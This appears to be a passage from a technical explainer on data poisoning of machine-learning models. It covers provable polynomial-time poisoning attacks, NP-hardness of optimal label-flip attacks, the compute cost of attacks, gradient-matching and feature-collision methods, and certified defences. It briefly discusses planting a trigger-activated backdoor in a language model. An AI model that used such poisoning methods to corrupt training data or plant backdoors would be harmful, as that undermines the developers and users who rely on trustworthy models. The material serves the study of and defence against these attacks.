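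The attacker also has to find the best replacement but can't examine every possible email, so they draw a large random sample of correctly labelled emails, estimate q for each, and use the one with the highest estimate. This may miss an exceptionally good email, but only if such emails are so rare that they hardly affect the averages in the proof.

None of this raises the average budget noticeably. With Etesami and colleagues' settings, the polynomial-time version makes at most √(2m·ln(1/ε)) + δ changes on average, so the 372 in the table becomes at most 372.01. Their main theorem therefore covers any ε that is at least one over a fixed power of m, including the 1/m typical of standard guarantees for learners.

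Attackers who want to lower the filter's overall accuracy get a slightly weaker guarantee. They can easily check whether a filter blocks one message, but they have to estimate its error rate on fresh labelled emails and may misjudge filters close to the target. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody allow for this by lowering the target error rate by 1% of its value, so an attack meant to push the error above 5% guarantees only an error of at least 4.95%.

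### The link to coin-tossing protocols

The method comes from a problem in cryptography in which several parties who don't trust one another want to agree on a random bit. Each sends one message, and the messages together determine the bit. An attacker can corrupt some of the parties and change their messages. The question is how many parties the attacker must corrupt to control the bit.

In 2018 Kalai, Komargodski and Raz showed that, with n parties, corrupting about √n of them is always enough to make the bit nearly certain. Their attack was unsuitable for poisoning for two reasons. It takes exponential time, because it works through the full tree of possible messages. The attacker also can't always choose whether to force a 0 or a 1, because that depends on the protocol. A poisoner needs to make the bad event happen and would gain nothing from preventing it.

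The direction is a problem because their attacker has to decide whom to corrupt before seeing that party's message. Suppose, in a variant of the supplier example, that the bit is 1 unless at least one party sends a veto, and that half the time nobody does. The attacker can force a 0 by corrupting one party and sending a veto, but to force a 1 it would have to corrupt nearly everyone, because it doesn't know who is about to veto.

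Kalai and colleagues had also given a simpler attack for protocols with single-bit messages, where the attacker can always choose the direction. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody extended it to longer messages by letting the attacker read each message before deciding whether to change it. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park had introduced this kind of attacker in 2015, but their attack took exponential time and covered only single-round protocols. A poisoner who intercepts training emails can read them first, so the stronger assumption is easy to meet in this setting.

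The results then carried over to cryptography again. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that a polynomial-time attacker can set the bit to 1 with 99% probability by corrupting on the order of √n parties, even if the protocol takes up to n rounds. With MUCIO, the attacker can start from a much smaller chance. If the bit would otherwise be 1 with probability only 1/n, corrupting about √n parties, up to logarithmic factors, makes it 1 almost every time.

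In a protocol with several rounds, later messages may depend on earlier ones, so the proofs can't assume independence. The poisoning attack therefore also works on training data in which each email may reply to earlier ones, provided the attacker can sample realistic continuations of a given thread. The budget then counts only the attacker's own changes, since a changed email may lead honest correspondents to write different replies. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2018) similarly extends p-tampering to random processes whose parts depend on one another, in order to cover training data from several parties.

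### Why the attacker has to train on very different data

Each estimate of q requires filters trained on mostly fresh emails. For ten thousand fair bits, the first training sets differ from the original in about 5,000 positions, although the attacker ultimately changes only a few hundred. The lower bound for non-adaptive search, in which the attacker fixes all guesses in advance, rules out a less demanding method that stays within the budget.

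The proof uses the learner with a hidden coin toss for each position. A typical training set needs on the order of √m more helpful positions to reach the bad event. If the attacker changes k positions without knowing which changes help, about half help and half hurt. The net gain is usually around √k, which is far too small when k is well below m. One guess then succeeds with probability at most about exp(−c·m/k) for some constant c.

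If k is a fixed multiple of √m, this probability shrinks exponentially in √m, so the number of guesses must grow exponentially. Even with a budget as large as m^0.9, the probability shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/m. Etesami and colleagues describe their lower bound as exponential, but the formal theorem rules out every list of polynomial length. The theorem holds for any constant ε and δ that add up to less than 1. If they add up to more than 1, no tampering is needed, because leaving the data alone already fails with probability 1 − ε, which is less than δ.

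MUCIO avoids the bound by measuring the effect of one position at a time. At the first of 10,000 positions, the helpful value brings q to about 50.4% and the unhelpful one to about 49.6%. A single training run can't reveal this difference, but averaging over enough random continuations can, and this also reveals the hidden coin toss for that position.

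## Why finding the smallest poisoning set is NP-hard all the same

An attacker can find harmful changes in polynomial time, but other researchers have proved that computing an optimal poisoning attack, one that makes the fewest possible changes to a particular training set, is NP-hard even against some very simple learners. The results are compatible because the polynomial-time attack doesn't try to find that minimum.

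A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP, which most experts think impossible. (An NP-hard problem meets the second condition but need not meet the first.)

### Label flips against a linear filter

A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and blocks the email if the total reaches a cut-off. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu S and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can flip labels in the training set but can't alter the text. The attacker knows the filter will be linear, but not how the victim will train it.

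They define the robustness of a training set as the smallest number of label flips after which some linear filter fits every label and classifies one target message as the attacker wants. This equals the fewest training emails that a linear filter must misclassify, under the original labels, to classify the target that way. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

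The problem is in NP because anyone given a suitable filter can check it by counting its mistakes. To show the problem is also as hard as anything in NP, Gupta and colleagues turned vertex cover, an NP-complete problem, into a poisoning problem. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and the vertex cover problem is to decide whether a graph has a cover smaller than a given size.

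The smallest vertex cover of a triangle with vertices A, B and C has two vertices, because one vertex covers only two of the three edges. To translate the triangle into emails, we give each vertex a word ("invoice", "meeting" and "report") and add a fourth word, "pills". Each vertex becomes a legitimate email that contains only its own word. Each edge becomes a spam email that contains "pills" and the words of the edge's two vertices. The attacker wants the filter to deliver an email that contains only "pills".

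Suppose for now that the cut-off is zero. Before the attack, a filter with weights of −1 for each of the three vertex words and 3 for "pills" fits all six emails and blocks the target. After the attacker flips the labels of A and B, a filter with weights of 3, 3 and −1 for the vertex words and −1 for "pills" fits the new labels and delivers the target.

| Email | Stands for | Original label | Score before | Label after attack | Score after |
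|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoice | A | legitimate | −1 | spam | 3 |
| meeting | B | legitimate | −1 | spam | 3 |
| report | C | legitimate | −1 | legitimate | −1 |
| invoice, meeting, pills | edge AB | spam | 1 | spam | 5 |
| meeting, report, pills | edge BC | spam | 1 | spam | 1 |
| invoice, report, pills | edge AC | spam | 1 | spam | 1 |
| pills | target | none | 3 | none | −1 |

One flip would not be enough. To deliver the target, the filter must give "pills" a negative weight. The email for edge BC still has to score at least zero, so "meeting" or "report" must have a positive weight. The filter then blocks the email that contains only that word, so the attacker must have flipped its label. The same holds for every edge, so the flipped vertices form a vertex cover. The attacker could flip an edge's label instead, but flipping the label of one of its endpoints also covers that edge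 and takes no more flips.

The smallest number of flips therefore equals the size of the smallest vertex cover. The same construction works for any graph and needs only one email per vertex and one per edge, so a fast method for finding the fewest flips would also solve vertex cover quickly.

The published proof has a gap, because it allows the filter to have any cut-off. With a weight of 4 for every word and a cut-off of 10, the filter fits the original six emails and delivers "pills" without any flips. For a graph with n vertices, adding n + 1 blank emails marked as spam fixes this. A blank email scores zero, so the cut-off must be zero or below, and the rest of the proof then works unchanged. The attacker could avoid this constraint only by flipping all n + 1 blank emails, which takes more flips than flipping every vertex.

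### Bounds on fifteen data sets

Gupta and colleagues can compute the exact robustness of small training sets, but the time this takes grows exponentially. For larger sets, they compute an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they add m + 1 copies of the target with the attacker's label, train a linear classifier on the enlarged set, and count the original examples it gets wrong. Flipping the labels of those examples is enough for the attack to succeed. For the lower bound, they split the training set at random into small pieces, solve each piece exactly and add up the results. Any classifier that gives the target the attacker's label must make at least that many mistakes on the training set.

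They ran both methods on 15 public data sets with between 1,335 and 80,136 training examples. The table shows averages over many targets for five of these data sets. The last column shows the share of targets that received the wanted label when a victim trained on data containing the upper bound's flips.

| Data set | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
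| Handwritten digits (0 or 4) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Emo (text) | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 97% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 7.7 | 4,256 | 100% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The upper bounds range from under 1% of the training set to about 32%. In one case, two flipped labels were enough for some linear classifier to classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The lower bounds are much less informative, averaging below one flip on 11 of the 15 data sets. One likely reason is that a small piece is easy to fit, whatever label the target has. Computing the upper bound took less than two minutes per target, and computing the lower bound took less than four.

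The success rate on the digits is low because the definition of robustness requires only that some linear classifier fits the flipped labels and misclassifies the target. The victim's training procedure may well pick a different classifier. An attacker who wants to be sure of fooling a particular learner has to account for how that learner trains.

### Searching for the exact optimum

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) includes the training procedure in the search. A mixed-integer program optimizes a quantity under constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Solvers can discard large groups of candidates at once, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially.

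The program has a yes-or-no variable for each training example, which records whether the attacker changes it. Constraints describe every step of training: the model's output on each example, the error, the gradient, and the resulting update to the weights. The remaining constraints describe how the trained model classifies the test examples. The starting weights and the order of the examples are fixed, so a result holds for one random seed. Any solution the solver finds along the way is a working attack. The solver also keeps an upper limit on the damage any attack could do, and when the best attack found reaches that limit, it is optimal.

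In all their experiments, Sosnin and colleagues used a model with a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples, and they stopped each run after an hour. On a synthetic set of 100 points, the solver could prove an attack optimal only for budgets of up to five label flips. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. With larger budgets, the solver still returned a valid limit on the damage, but that limit was not necessarily exact.

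The difficulty depends on more than size. On a regression task with 320 medical records, the solver found an optimal way to alter 50 of the target values by a limited amount to keep the training error high. Regression is easier to encode because its error doesn't need yes-or-no variables.

### Hardness depends on the learner and the goal

The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each message the label of the most similar training example. An attacker with only one target can simply insert a copy of it with the wanted label. The problem is harder when the attacker has many targets and can insert only one example. Each target is surrounded by a region in which a new example would become its nearest neighbour, so the attacker has to find a point that lies in as many of these regions as possible. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022) proved in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*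 that this is NP-hard. They also found that inserting examples one at a time, choosing each for its immediate gain, works well in practice.

Bagging poses a similar problem. The victim trains many sub-models on random samples of the training set and combines their predictions by vote. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022), Chen, Li and colleagues assume the worst case, in which changing an example gives the attacker full control of every sub-model trained on it. The attacker then needs the smallest set of examples that affects more than half of the sub-models, and finding it is an NP-hard covering problem. Here too, an attacker who keeps choosing the example that affects the most additional sub-models needs at most a logarithmic factor more examples than the minimum.

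For some learners, even the exact minimum can be found in polynomial time. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) do this for idealised neural networks of infinite width in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. If such a network trains on a regression loss, its output is a weighted sum of the training labels. With two classes, flipping a label therefore moves the output by a fixed amount, so the attacker can find the minimum by making the most effective flips first.

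### Why both results are true

With 10,000 emails and an ε of 0.1%, the polynomial-time attack may make up to 679 changes, even if ten well-chosen ones would have been enough for that training set. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody make this point when they compare their problem with nearest-neighbour search. They need a small average distance, but not a nearly optimal answer for each starting point.

The theorem also concerns training sets drawn at random, whereas an NP-hardness proof may use any training set. Suppose we try to solve vertex cover with the polynomial-time attack. A graph whose vertices and edges total 100 becomes a training set of 100 different emails. If the training emails are drawn independently and uniformly from those 100, the chance of drawing each exactly once is about one in 10⁴². Under the theorem, the attack may fail on a share δ of all training sets, so with δ at 1% it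 could fail on every set that contains each email once. Making δ small enough to rule this out doesn't help, because Etesami and colleagues' bound on the running time grows with 1/δ. Even if the attack did succeed, it might not find the smallest set of changes.

The attackers also have different powers. Gupta and colleagues' attacker gives emails false labels, while the polynomial-time attacker replaces whole emails with correctly labelled ones. This difference makes their budgets hard to compare, but it doesn't reconcile the results, because Vartanian and colleagues' attacker can insert whole examples and finding the best one is still NP-hard.

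### What hardness offers a defender

NP-hardness gives a defender little protection, because an attacker rarely needs the exact minimum. An attacker can easily poison even the training sets in Gupta and colleagues' proof with at most twice as many flips as necessary. The attacker picks any uncovered edge, flips both of its ends, and repeats until every edge is covered. Any cover must include at least one end of each picked edge, and these edges share no ends, so the result is at most double the minimum. This shortcut doesn't extend to every training set for a linear filter, but the upper bounds show that an attacker can often find a usable set of flips in minutes.

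Cryptographers face the same issue when they choose problems on which to base encryption. Keys are random, so a problem has to be hard on typical instances, and NP-hardness guarantees only that some instances are hard. For poisoning, the polynomial-time theorem shows that typical instances are not hard in this sense, provided that the bad event has a non-negligible probability and the attacker can make about √m changes. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who can make far fewer changes, such as when a defender limits tampering to a handful of examples, but NP-hardness doesn't show that such a defender is safe.

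If anything, the hardness burdens the defender more than the attacker. The attacker needs only one set of changes that works and can check it with a single training run. A defender who wants to guarantee a prediction has to rule out every set within the budget, and if NP ≠ coNP, as is widely believed, there is generally no short proof that an instance of an NP-complete problem has no solution. Gupta and colleagues' lower bounds, most of them close to zero, reflect this difficulty. Defenders can avoid it by choosing a learner whose structure limits the influence of each example. In bagging, if each example reaches at most five of 1,000 sub-models, simple division shows that an attacker must change more than 100 examples to reach a majority.

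## The cost of the attack in training runs

In the polynomial-time attack, the attacker must complete a full training run each time they check whether the bad event happens. Whether anyone could carry out the attack depends on how long a run takes and how many the attacker needs. One run might take milliseconds for a filter that counts words, or months for a large language model.

### Counting the runs

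The attacker uses nearly all the training runs to estimate q, the partial expectation. Suppose each estimate uses N runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, the observed share of bad events differs from q by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nt²). If the attacker will accept a probability η of an error that large, N = ln(2/η)/(2t²) runs per estimate is enough.

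The additive attack turns on whether an email changes q by at least λ, so the estimates have to be finer than λ. Suppose λ = 1/√m and the attacker wants errors of at most λ/4. The number of runs for one estimate is then

8m · ln(2/η)

At each of the m positions, the attacker needs an estimate of q before the email arrives, another with the arriving email in place, and one more for each of k candidate replacements. The total is

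8m²(k + 2) · ln(2/η)

The table shows the number of training runs for η = one in a million and k = 0. An attacker with k = 0 has no replacements to offer and can only measure the effect of the emails that arrive, so these figures leave out part of the work that an attacker with replacements would do.

| Training examples (m) | Time per run | Runs per estimate | Runs in total | Time, one run after another |
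|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 12,000 | 2.3 million | 39 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 millisecond | 120,000 | 230 million | 2.7 days |
| 10,000 | 1 second | 1.2 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 735 years |
| 1 billion | 1 second | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 7 trillion years |

With ten candidates at each position, the total rises from 735 years to about 4,400. Doubling the training set quadruples the number of runs and usually also makes each run longer.

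The last row favors the attacker, since nobody can train a model on a billion documents in a second. If each run takes 10²⁵ operations, the attack would take about 2.3 × 10⁴⁵ operations, or 230 quintillion times as many as the victim uses for training. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train is large, but not unusually large. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk cover systems above this level, as Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

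### The theorem asks for more

Even these figures are too low for an attack with a guarantee. For a bad event with a 50% chance and a training set of 10,000 emails, the additive attack needs a λ of about 0.0016, rather than 0.01, to keep its failure probability to 1%. The number of runs is proportional to 1/λ², so the smaller λ requires 37 times as many runs and raises the total from 735 years to about 27,000.

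The published proof also requires much more accurate estimates. It adds up the estimated changes in q over all m positions, so the errors can add up too. An error of 0.0025 at each of 10,000 positions could total 25, while q always lies between 0 and 1. In this example, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's settings require an accuracy of about one part in eight million. The attacker must also try about 130 million candidates at each position to be nearly sure of finding one close to the best. Run exactly as published, the algorithm takes about 7 × 10²⁸ training runs.

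Apart from logarithmic factors, that count grows as m^5.5, compared with m² for the simple formula. The paper states a larger running time, with a factor of m¹², because it rounds the sample sizes up generously and includes the time to write out each training set.

A more careful proof could probably require fewer training runs. The published one uses a single number to limit both the size of an error and the chance of a bad estimate. Making errors smaller takes many more runs, while making bad estimates rarer takes few, because η appears only inside a logarithm. The simple formula is therefore a rough and optimistic figure for running the algorithm directly, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that an attack with that many runs would work.

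### Rare events cost more to measure

MUCIO needs estimates whose error is small relative to q. Estimating q to within a fraction t of its value takes about

3 · ln(2/η) / (t²q)

runs. At the start of the attack q equals ε, so for the same threshold MUCIO pays a further factor of about 1/ε.

With 10,000 emails and an ε of 0.1%, MUCIO's best threshold is 0.037. Measuring q to within a quarter of that takes about 500 million training runs, and doing so twice at each position takes 10¹³ runs. At one second per run, that is around 320,000 years.

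MUCIO still needs far fewer training runs than the additive attack for events this rare. The additive attack has to shrink λ in proportion to ε, so the number of runs per estimate grows as 1/ε². At its formal threshold for an ε of 0.1%, a single estimate takes more than 2 × 10¹³ runs.

The formal version of MUCIO loses some of this advantage because Etesami and colleagues fix the number of runs in advance. They set it high enough that estimates remain good until q falls to the point at which the attacker gives up, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in this example. An attacker could avoid many of these runs by starting with few and adding more only when q turns out to be small.

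### What can run in parallel

The runs for one estimate are independent of one another, as are the estimates for different candidates at the same position. An attacker with 2.3 million machines could therefore finish one position of the 10,000-email example in the time one run takes.

The attacker has to work through the positions in order, because each estimate starts from the emails already settled on. So 10,000 emails take 10,000 rounds, or just under three hours if each round takes a second. For a billion documents and a training run that lasts a month, the rounds would take some 80 million years, with 230 billion training runs going at once.

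An attacker who works online must also make each decision before the next email arrives. In the 10,000-email example, the training runs for a single position take 27 days on one machine.

Some learners read their examples once, in a known order. With these learners, the attacker can save the model partly trained on the emails already settled and resume from there in each run. This halves the average length of a run without changing the guarantee.

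### How far the cost could fall

All these figures assume a direct implementation of the published algorithms. They are not proven minimums, and an attacker can sometimes succeed with far fewer training runs.

The attacker can reduce the number of training runs by pairing them. To compare two versions of an email, the attacker follows both with the same random emails and counts how often the outcomes differ. For ten thousand fair bits and an ε of 50%, changing a single bit changes the outcome less than 1% of the time, so most pairs agree and the measured difference has little noise. About 80,000 paired runs then measure the effect of a bit at least as precisely as 2.3 million unpaired runs. Pairing helps less if the learner's outcome often flips when any one email changes.

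The lower bounds of Etesami and colleagues don't apply to adaptive attacks like MUCIO that also test training sets beyond the budget, so they don't rule out a large reduction in training runs. But their argument gives a weak bound for every attacker. An attacker who makes T training runs gets T yes-or-no answers, and so can end up with at most 2ᵀ different training sets. For the learner with a hidden coin toss at each position, any one set with b changes succeeds with probability at most about exp(−c·m/b), where c is a constant. T must therefore be at least on the order of m/b. For a budget near √m, this is on the order of √m runs, or about a hundred when m is 10,000.

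There is a huge gap between a hundred runs and 2.3 × 10¹⁰. For the hidden-coin learner itself, about 10,000 runs are enough:

1. Draw random training sets until one of them produces the bad event.
2. Turn the original set into that one step by step, and find the change at which the outcome flips. Repeatedly halving the range takes about 14 runs.
3. At this tipping point a single vote decides the outcome, so one run per position reveals whether changing that email helps or hurts.
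4. Go back to the original set and make only helpful changes.

At a second per run, this takes under three hours. It works because each email adds or removes exactly one vote, but the theorem also has to cover learners without this regularity. Practical attacks on neural networks also rely on a regularity of the learner, since small changes to the training data usually have smooth, calculable effects on the model.

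### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Researchers usually write a targeted attack on a neural network as a bilevel problem, which means one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker chooses the poison examples P to

minimise L(target, wanted label; w*)

where w* is the set of weights that minimises the training loss on data that include P.

L is the loss, which falls as the model gets closer to giving the target the label the attacker wants. The victim solves the inner problem by training the model, and the attacker solves the outer one. The problem is hard to solve directly because the poison affects the outer loss only through the trained model (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*).

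A big advantage of the formulation over the theorem's attack is that the attacker can use the loss to tell whether a failed attempt came close. An attacker who knows the model's architecture can also calculate which small change to each poison example would reduce the loss. But the formulation lacks the theorem's guarantee.

### Differentiating through training

Training a neural network means making many small updates to its weights. An attacker can treat the whole sequence of updates as one long formula and use calculus to find how a small change to each feature of each poison example would affect the final loss. In principle, one such calculation covers every feature at once and takes roughly as much computation as a few training runs. The attacker then adjusts the poison, trains again and repeats the process.

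The simplest way to compute this slope is to store the weights after every update, which takes a lot of memory. In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues applied back-gradient optimisation to poisoning. This method works backwards from the final weights, reconstructing earlier ones as needed. The attacker can also save time by tracing back only some of the updates, but this makes the slope less accurate.

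A slope describes only the effect of small adjustments. An attacker who follows it can get stuck where no small adjustment helps, even though a very different set of poison examples would succeed. MUCIO avoids this by measuring q over random continuations of the whole training set, which is also why it needs so many training runs.

### Gradient matching and feature collision

Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper, does not trace the training process. The attacker trains a clean model and calculates the change in its weights that would best make it give the target the label the attacker wants. The attacker then alters the poison images slightly, without changing their labels, until training on those images would move the weights in nearly the same direction. If the victim's training keeps moving the weights in that direction, the model learns to misclassify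 the target, which was not in its training data.

The attacker chooses the alterations for the weights of one clean model, but the victim's weights change throughout training. Nothing guarantees that the two directions will still match as those weights change. The method often works, but only experiments can show how often.

Feature collision, from 2018, is simpler and applies when the victim reuses an existing network and trains only its last layer. The rest of the network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. The attacker alters a correctly labelled image until its features resemble the target's, so the last layer tends to give both the same label. Bullseye polytope, a later method, surrounds the target's features with those of several altered images.

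Xu and colleagues report that one attack takes about 40 seconds with feature collision and 100 seconds with bullseye polytope on a single graphics card. Their gradient-matching experiments, which train a network from scratch on 50,000 images, took up to an hour and 40 minutes. The provable attack would need about 6 × 10¹¹ training runs on a data set of that size, according to the simple formula.

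### Small substitute models

An attacker who lacks the resources to retrain the victim's model, or has no access to it, can use a substitute. The attacker collects similar data, trains a model that approximates the target, designs the poison against that model, and then uses it on the real one. Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box poisoning attacks work this way.

Even the provable attack would be feasible if the attacker ran it on a substitute model trained on less data. Attacking a model trained on 1,000 examples takes 10¹² times fewer training runs than attacking one trained on a billion, and each run is much shorter. But the guarantee would then hold only for the substitute, and the victim's model may behave differently.

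The fair-bit learner shows how easily such an attack can fail. Suppose the substitute blocks the target message once 5,155 of the 10,000 emails are spam, but the victim's filter blocks it only at 5,175. The attacker stops making changes once the bad event is certain for the substitute. The count will often then be just above 5,155, and the victim's filter will let the message through. Aiming for a higher count would help, but the attacker doesn't know how much higher to aim, and every extra change uses up budget.

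The evidence on substitutes is mixed. Cinà and colleagues say that attacks transfer with high probability "under some mild conditions". Xu and colleagues, citing a 2021 benchmark of poisoning attacks, say that success drops severely, so they give their attacker full knowledge of the victim's data and training method. Their results are therefore a better guide to what a well-informed attacker can do than to what an outsider could do.

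### How unevenly the attacks succeed

The early papers on these methods reported high average success rates against image classifiers, for randomly chosen targets. The classifiers are tiny by current standards, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. But attacking classifiers this small takes so little compute that researchers can do it thousands of times and see how success varies from target to target.

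Xu and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used gradient matching to try to give each of 100 test images of planes all nine wrong labels in turn. The attacker could alter 1% of the training set, or 500 images, and the victim trained eight times from different random starting weights. The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. Of the 900 combinations of image and label, 58.67% succeeded in all eight trials, while 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them.

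They then tried to predict the difference without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how often each model classified a given test image correctly over all 40 passes through the data. For planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time against the 50 images that the clean models classified correctly most often, and 93.83% of the time against the 50 they classified correctly least often.

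Three pictures of cars show the same pattern. The attacks succeeded in 22% of trials on the picture that clean models classified correctly 99.9% of the time, 90% on the one they classified correctly 68% of the time, and 99% on the one they classified correctly 3% of the time.

This fits the theorem, in which a bad event takes fewer changes to cause if it is already fairly likely. It also means that some of the successes may not be due to the poison. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and label in the main experiment, a clean model already gave the target label. Xu and colleagues removed these when they compared labels with one another, since they would count as successes without any attack.

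Consistency also predicts an attack's success much better for images at the extremes than for those in the middle. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, which explains about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope the correlation was −0.511. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes and only 500 training images per class, the pattern sometimes reversed. For one wanted label, gradient matching succeeded against 66% of the most consistent images and 25% of the least consistent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to models that had not learned the classes well enough for their record during training to be very informative.

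A model's confidence at the end of training cannot replace that record. In a test on images of planes, the model's average confidence was over 99.8% in both groups, but attacks succeeded 47% of the time against the more consistent group and 91% against the other.

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest targets and that defenders should protect the easiest ones. Whether the figure for the easiest or the hardest targets matters more depends on how freely the attacker can choose a target. A spammer who needs only one of a thousand messages to get through can pick an easy target, while a firm that wants to block one particular rival's message has to target that message even if it is a hard one.

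Altering more images helps the attack less than one might expect. Against ten easy target images, gradient matching succeeded 70% of the time by altering only 0.1% of the training set, or 50 images. Against ten hard ones, it succeeded 64% of the time with 1% of the training set, 78% with 2%, and 73% with 5%, so the 1,500 images added between 2% and 5% brought no benefit.

The theorem suggests that these hard images can still be attacked successfully. For 50,000 training examples, about 2,250 changes are enough for MUCIO to succeed 99% of the time, even if ε is one in a billion. Gradient matching altered 2,500 images and still failed in more than a quarter of trials. The comparison is loose, because gradient matching is limited to imperceptible alterations, while MUCIO can swap in any correctly labelled image and has access to the victim's exact training procedure. Even so, a defender shouldn't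 take the failure of an attack that uses little compute as evidence that no successful poisoned training set exists.

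## What the theorem assumes, and learners that resist small numbers of changes

The polynomial-time theorem guarantees a successful attack only if its assumptions hold, and several of them fit a small email archive better than a training set gathered from the web. Even when they all hold, a defender can choose a learner whose predictions provably stay the same after a small number of changes to the training data.

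### Independent examples and a supply of fresh ones

The theorem treats the training examples as independent draws, but web pages often copy one another. Suppose the archive of 10,000 emails consists of 100 newsletters with 100 copies each, and each newsletter is equally likely to be spam or legitimate. The crude learner, which blocks the target message when the spam count reaches a threshold, now has 100 independent inputs, so the count varies ten times as much. For the bad event to have a 0.1% chance, the threshold must be 6,600 instead of 5,155. Starting from an average training set, the attacker has to change 1,600 emails instead of 155.

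Copying can also help the attacker. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's proof extends to dependent examples if the attacker's changes affect the later ones. For example, if 100 emails copy a newsletter, an attacker who alters the newsletter before anyone copies it alters all 100 emails with one change, while an attacker who can only edit the finished archive has to alter every copy.

The attacker also needs a sampler, which returns a fresh, correctly labelled example on request. With 10,000 emails, an average training run uses about 5,000 fresh ones, so the 2.3 × 10¹⁰ runs in the simple estimate would use about 10¹⁴ fresh emails. The attacker can draw them from a finite pool, such as a public crawl of the web, if the victim's training set is a random sample from that pool. But a developer who trains on nearly all the suitable text leaves no larger pool to draw from. An attacker could still resample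 the training set, but the theorem doesn't bound the error in the resulting estimates of q.

### An exact copy of the learner

The attacker's copy of the training procedure has to include the random starting weights, the order of the examples and every filter the victim applies to the data. Engineers who train a large model may adjust the data or restart a run partway through, and the attacker would have to reproduce those decisions too.

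The procedure must also be deterministic, which neural network training usually isn't by default. Levine and Feizi (2020) needed this property for their defence in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, so they sorted the training images before each run and fixed the random seed, the number from which a computer generates all its "random" choices.

### Private randomness

Suppose a filter ignores its training emails and blocks the target message if a secret coin lands heads. The bad event has a 50% chance, and no change to the data can raise it. The theorem would be false for such learners, so it has to exclude them.

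Secret randomness can also protect a learner that does use its data. Suppose each of 10,000 emails is equally likely to be spam or legitimate, and the filter blocks the target if at least half of them are spam. An attacker who replaces 100 legitimate emails with spam raises the chance of a block from 50% to about 98%. Now suppose the filter secretly picks 101 of the emails at random and blocks the target if most of those are spam. On average, only one of the attacker's 100 changes is in the sample, and the chance of a block is about 58%. If the attacker knew which emails the filter would pick, changing a dozen of them would be enough to get the target blocked 99% of the time.

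The defender doesn't need to keep the randomness secret. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that any guarantee achievable with private randomness is also achievable when the attacker sees the random bits in advance. In the example, the filter would first calculate what share of all possible samples of 101 emails would lead to a block. It would then draw a random number between 0 and 1 and block the target if the number is below that share. The attack raises the share from about 50% to 58%, so it changes the decision only if the number falls between the two, and knowing the number doesn't help the attacker find a weak spot in the data.

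Once the random number is known, this filter is a deterministic learner and the theorem applies to it. But if the number is 0.9, a block requires about 5,630 spam emails, and fewer than one in 10³⁰ training sets would contain that many by chance. The attacker then has to make around 630 changes instead of 100.

Ordinary neural network training is random too, but this may offer little protection. An attacker can define the bad event as "at least half of all seeds produce the error", which depends only on the data. If that event has a non-negligible chance, the theorem applies. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on small image classifiers, more than half of the attacks succeeded from all eight random starting points.

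### Access to every example, and a bad event that can already happen

The theorem assumes an attacker who sees each example as it arrives and may replace any of them. On the web, an attacker can usually add pages or edit the ones they control, but can't replace other people's. This restriction can make an attack impossible. An example is the filter that blocks the target message unless the training set contains an email from one particular supplier. Once such an email has arrived, an attacker who can only add emails can't get the message blocked.

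On the web, the replacements would look like ordinary pages, so a defender who searches for strange documents might not find them.

The bad event must be easy to check and must already have some chance ε of happening. A wrong answer to one borderline question may meet both conditions. A backdoor that makes a model print a particular 20-word sentence whenever it sees a random code is also easy to check but very unlikely to arise by accident. If its chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the training set contains a billion documents, about 485,000 changes, or 0.05% of the data, are still enough under the existence theorem. But an attacker using the polynomial-time attack would need around 10¹⁰⁰ training runs to see the event even once.

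### Deep Partition Aggregation

A certificate is a proof that a given prediction can't change if at most a stated number of training examples are altered. Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation, produces one for each prediction. It works as follows:

1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
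2. The defender trains a separate model on each part.
3. The k models vote on each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

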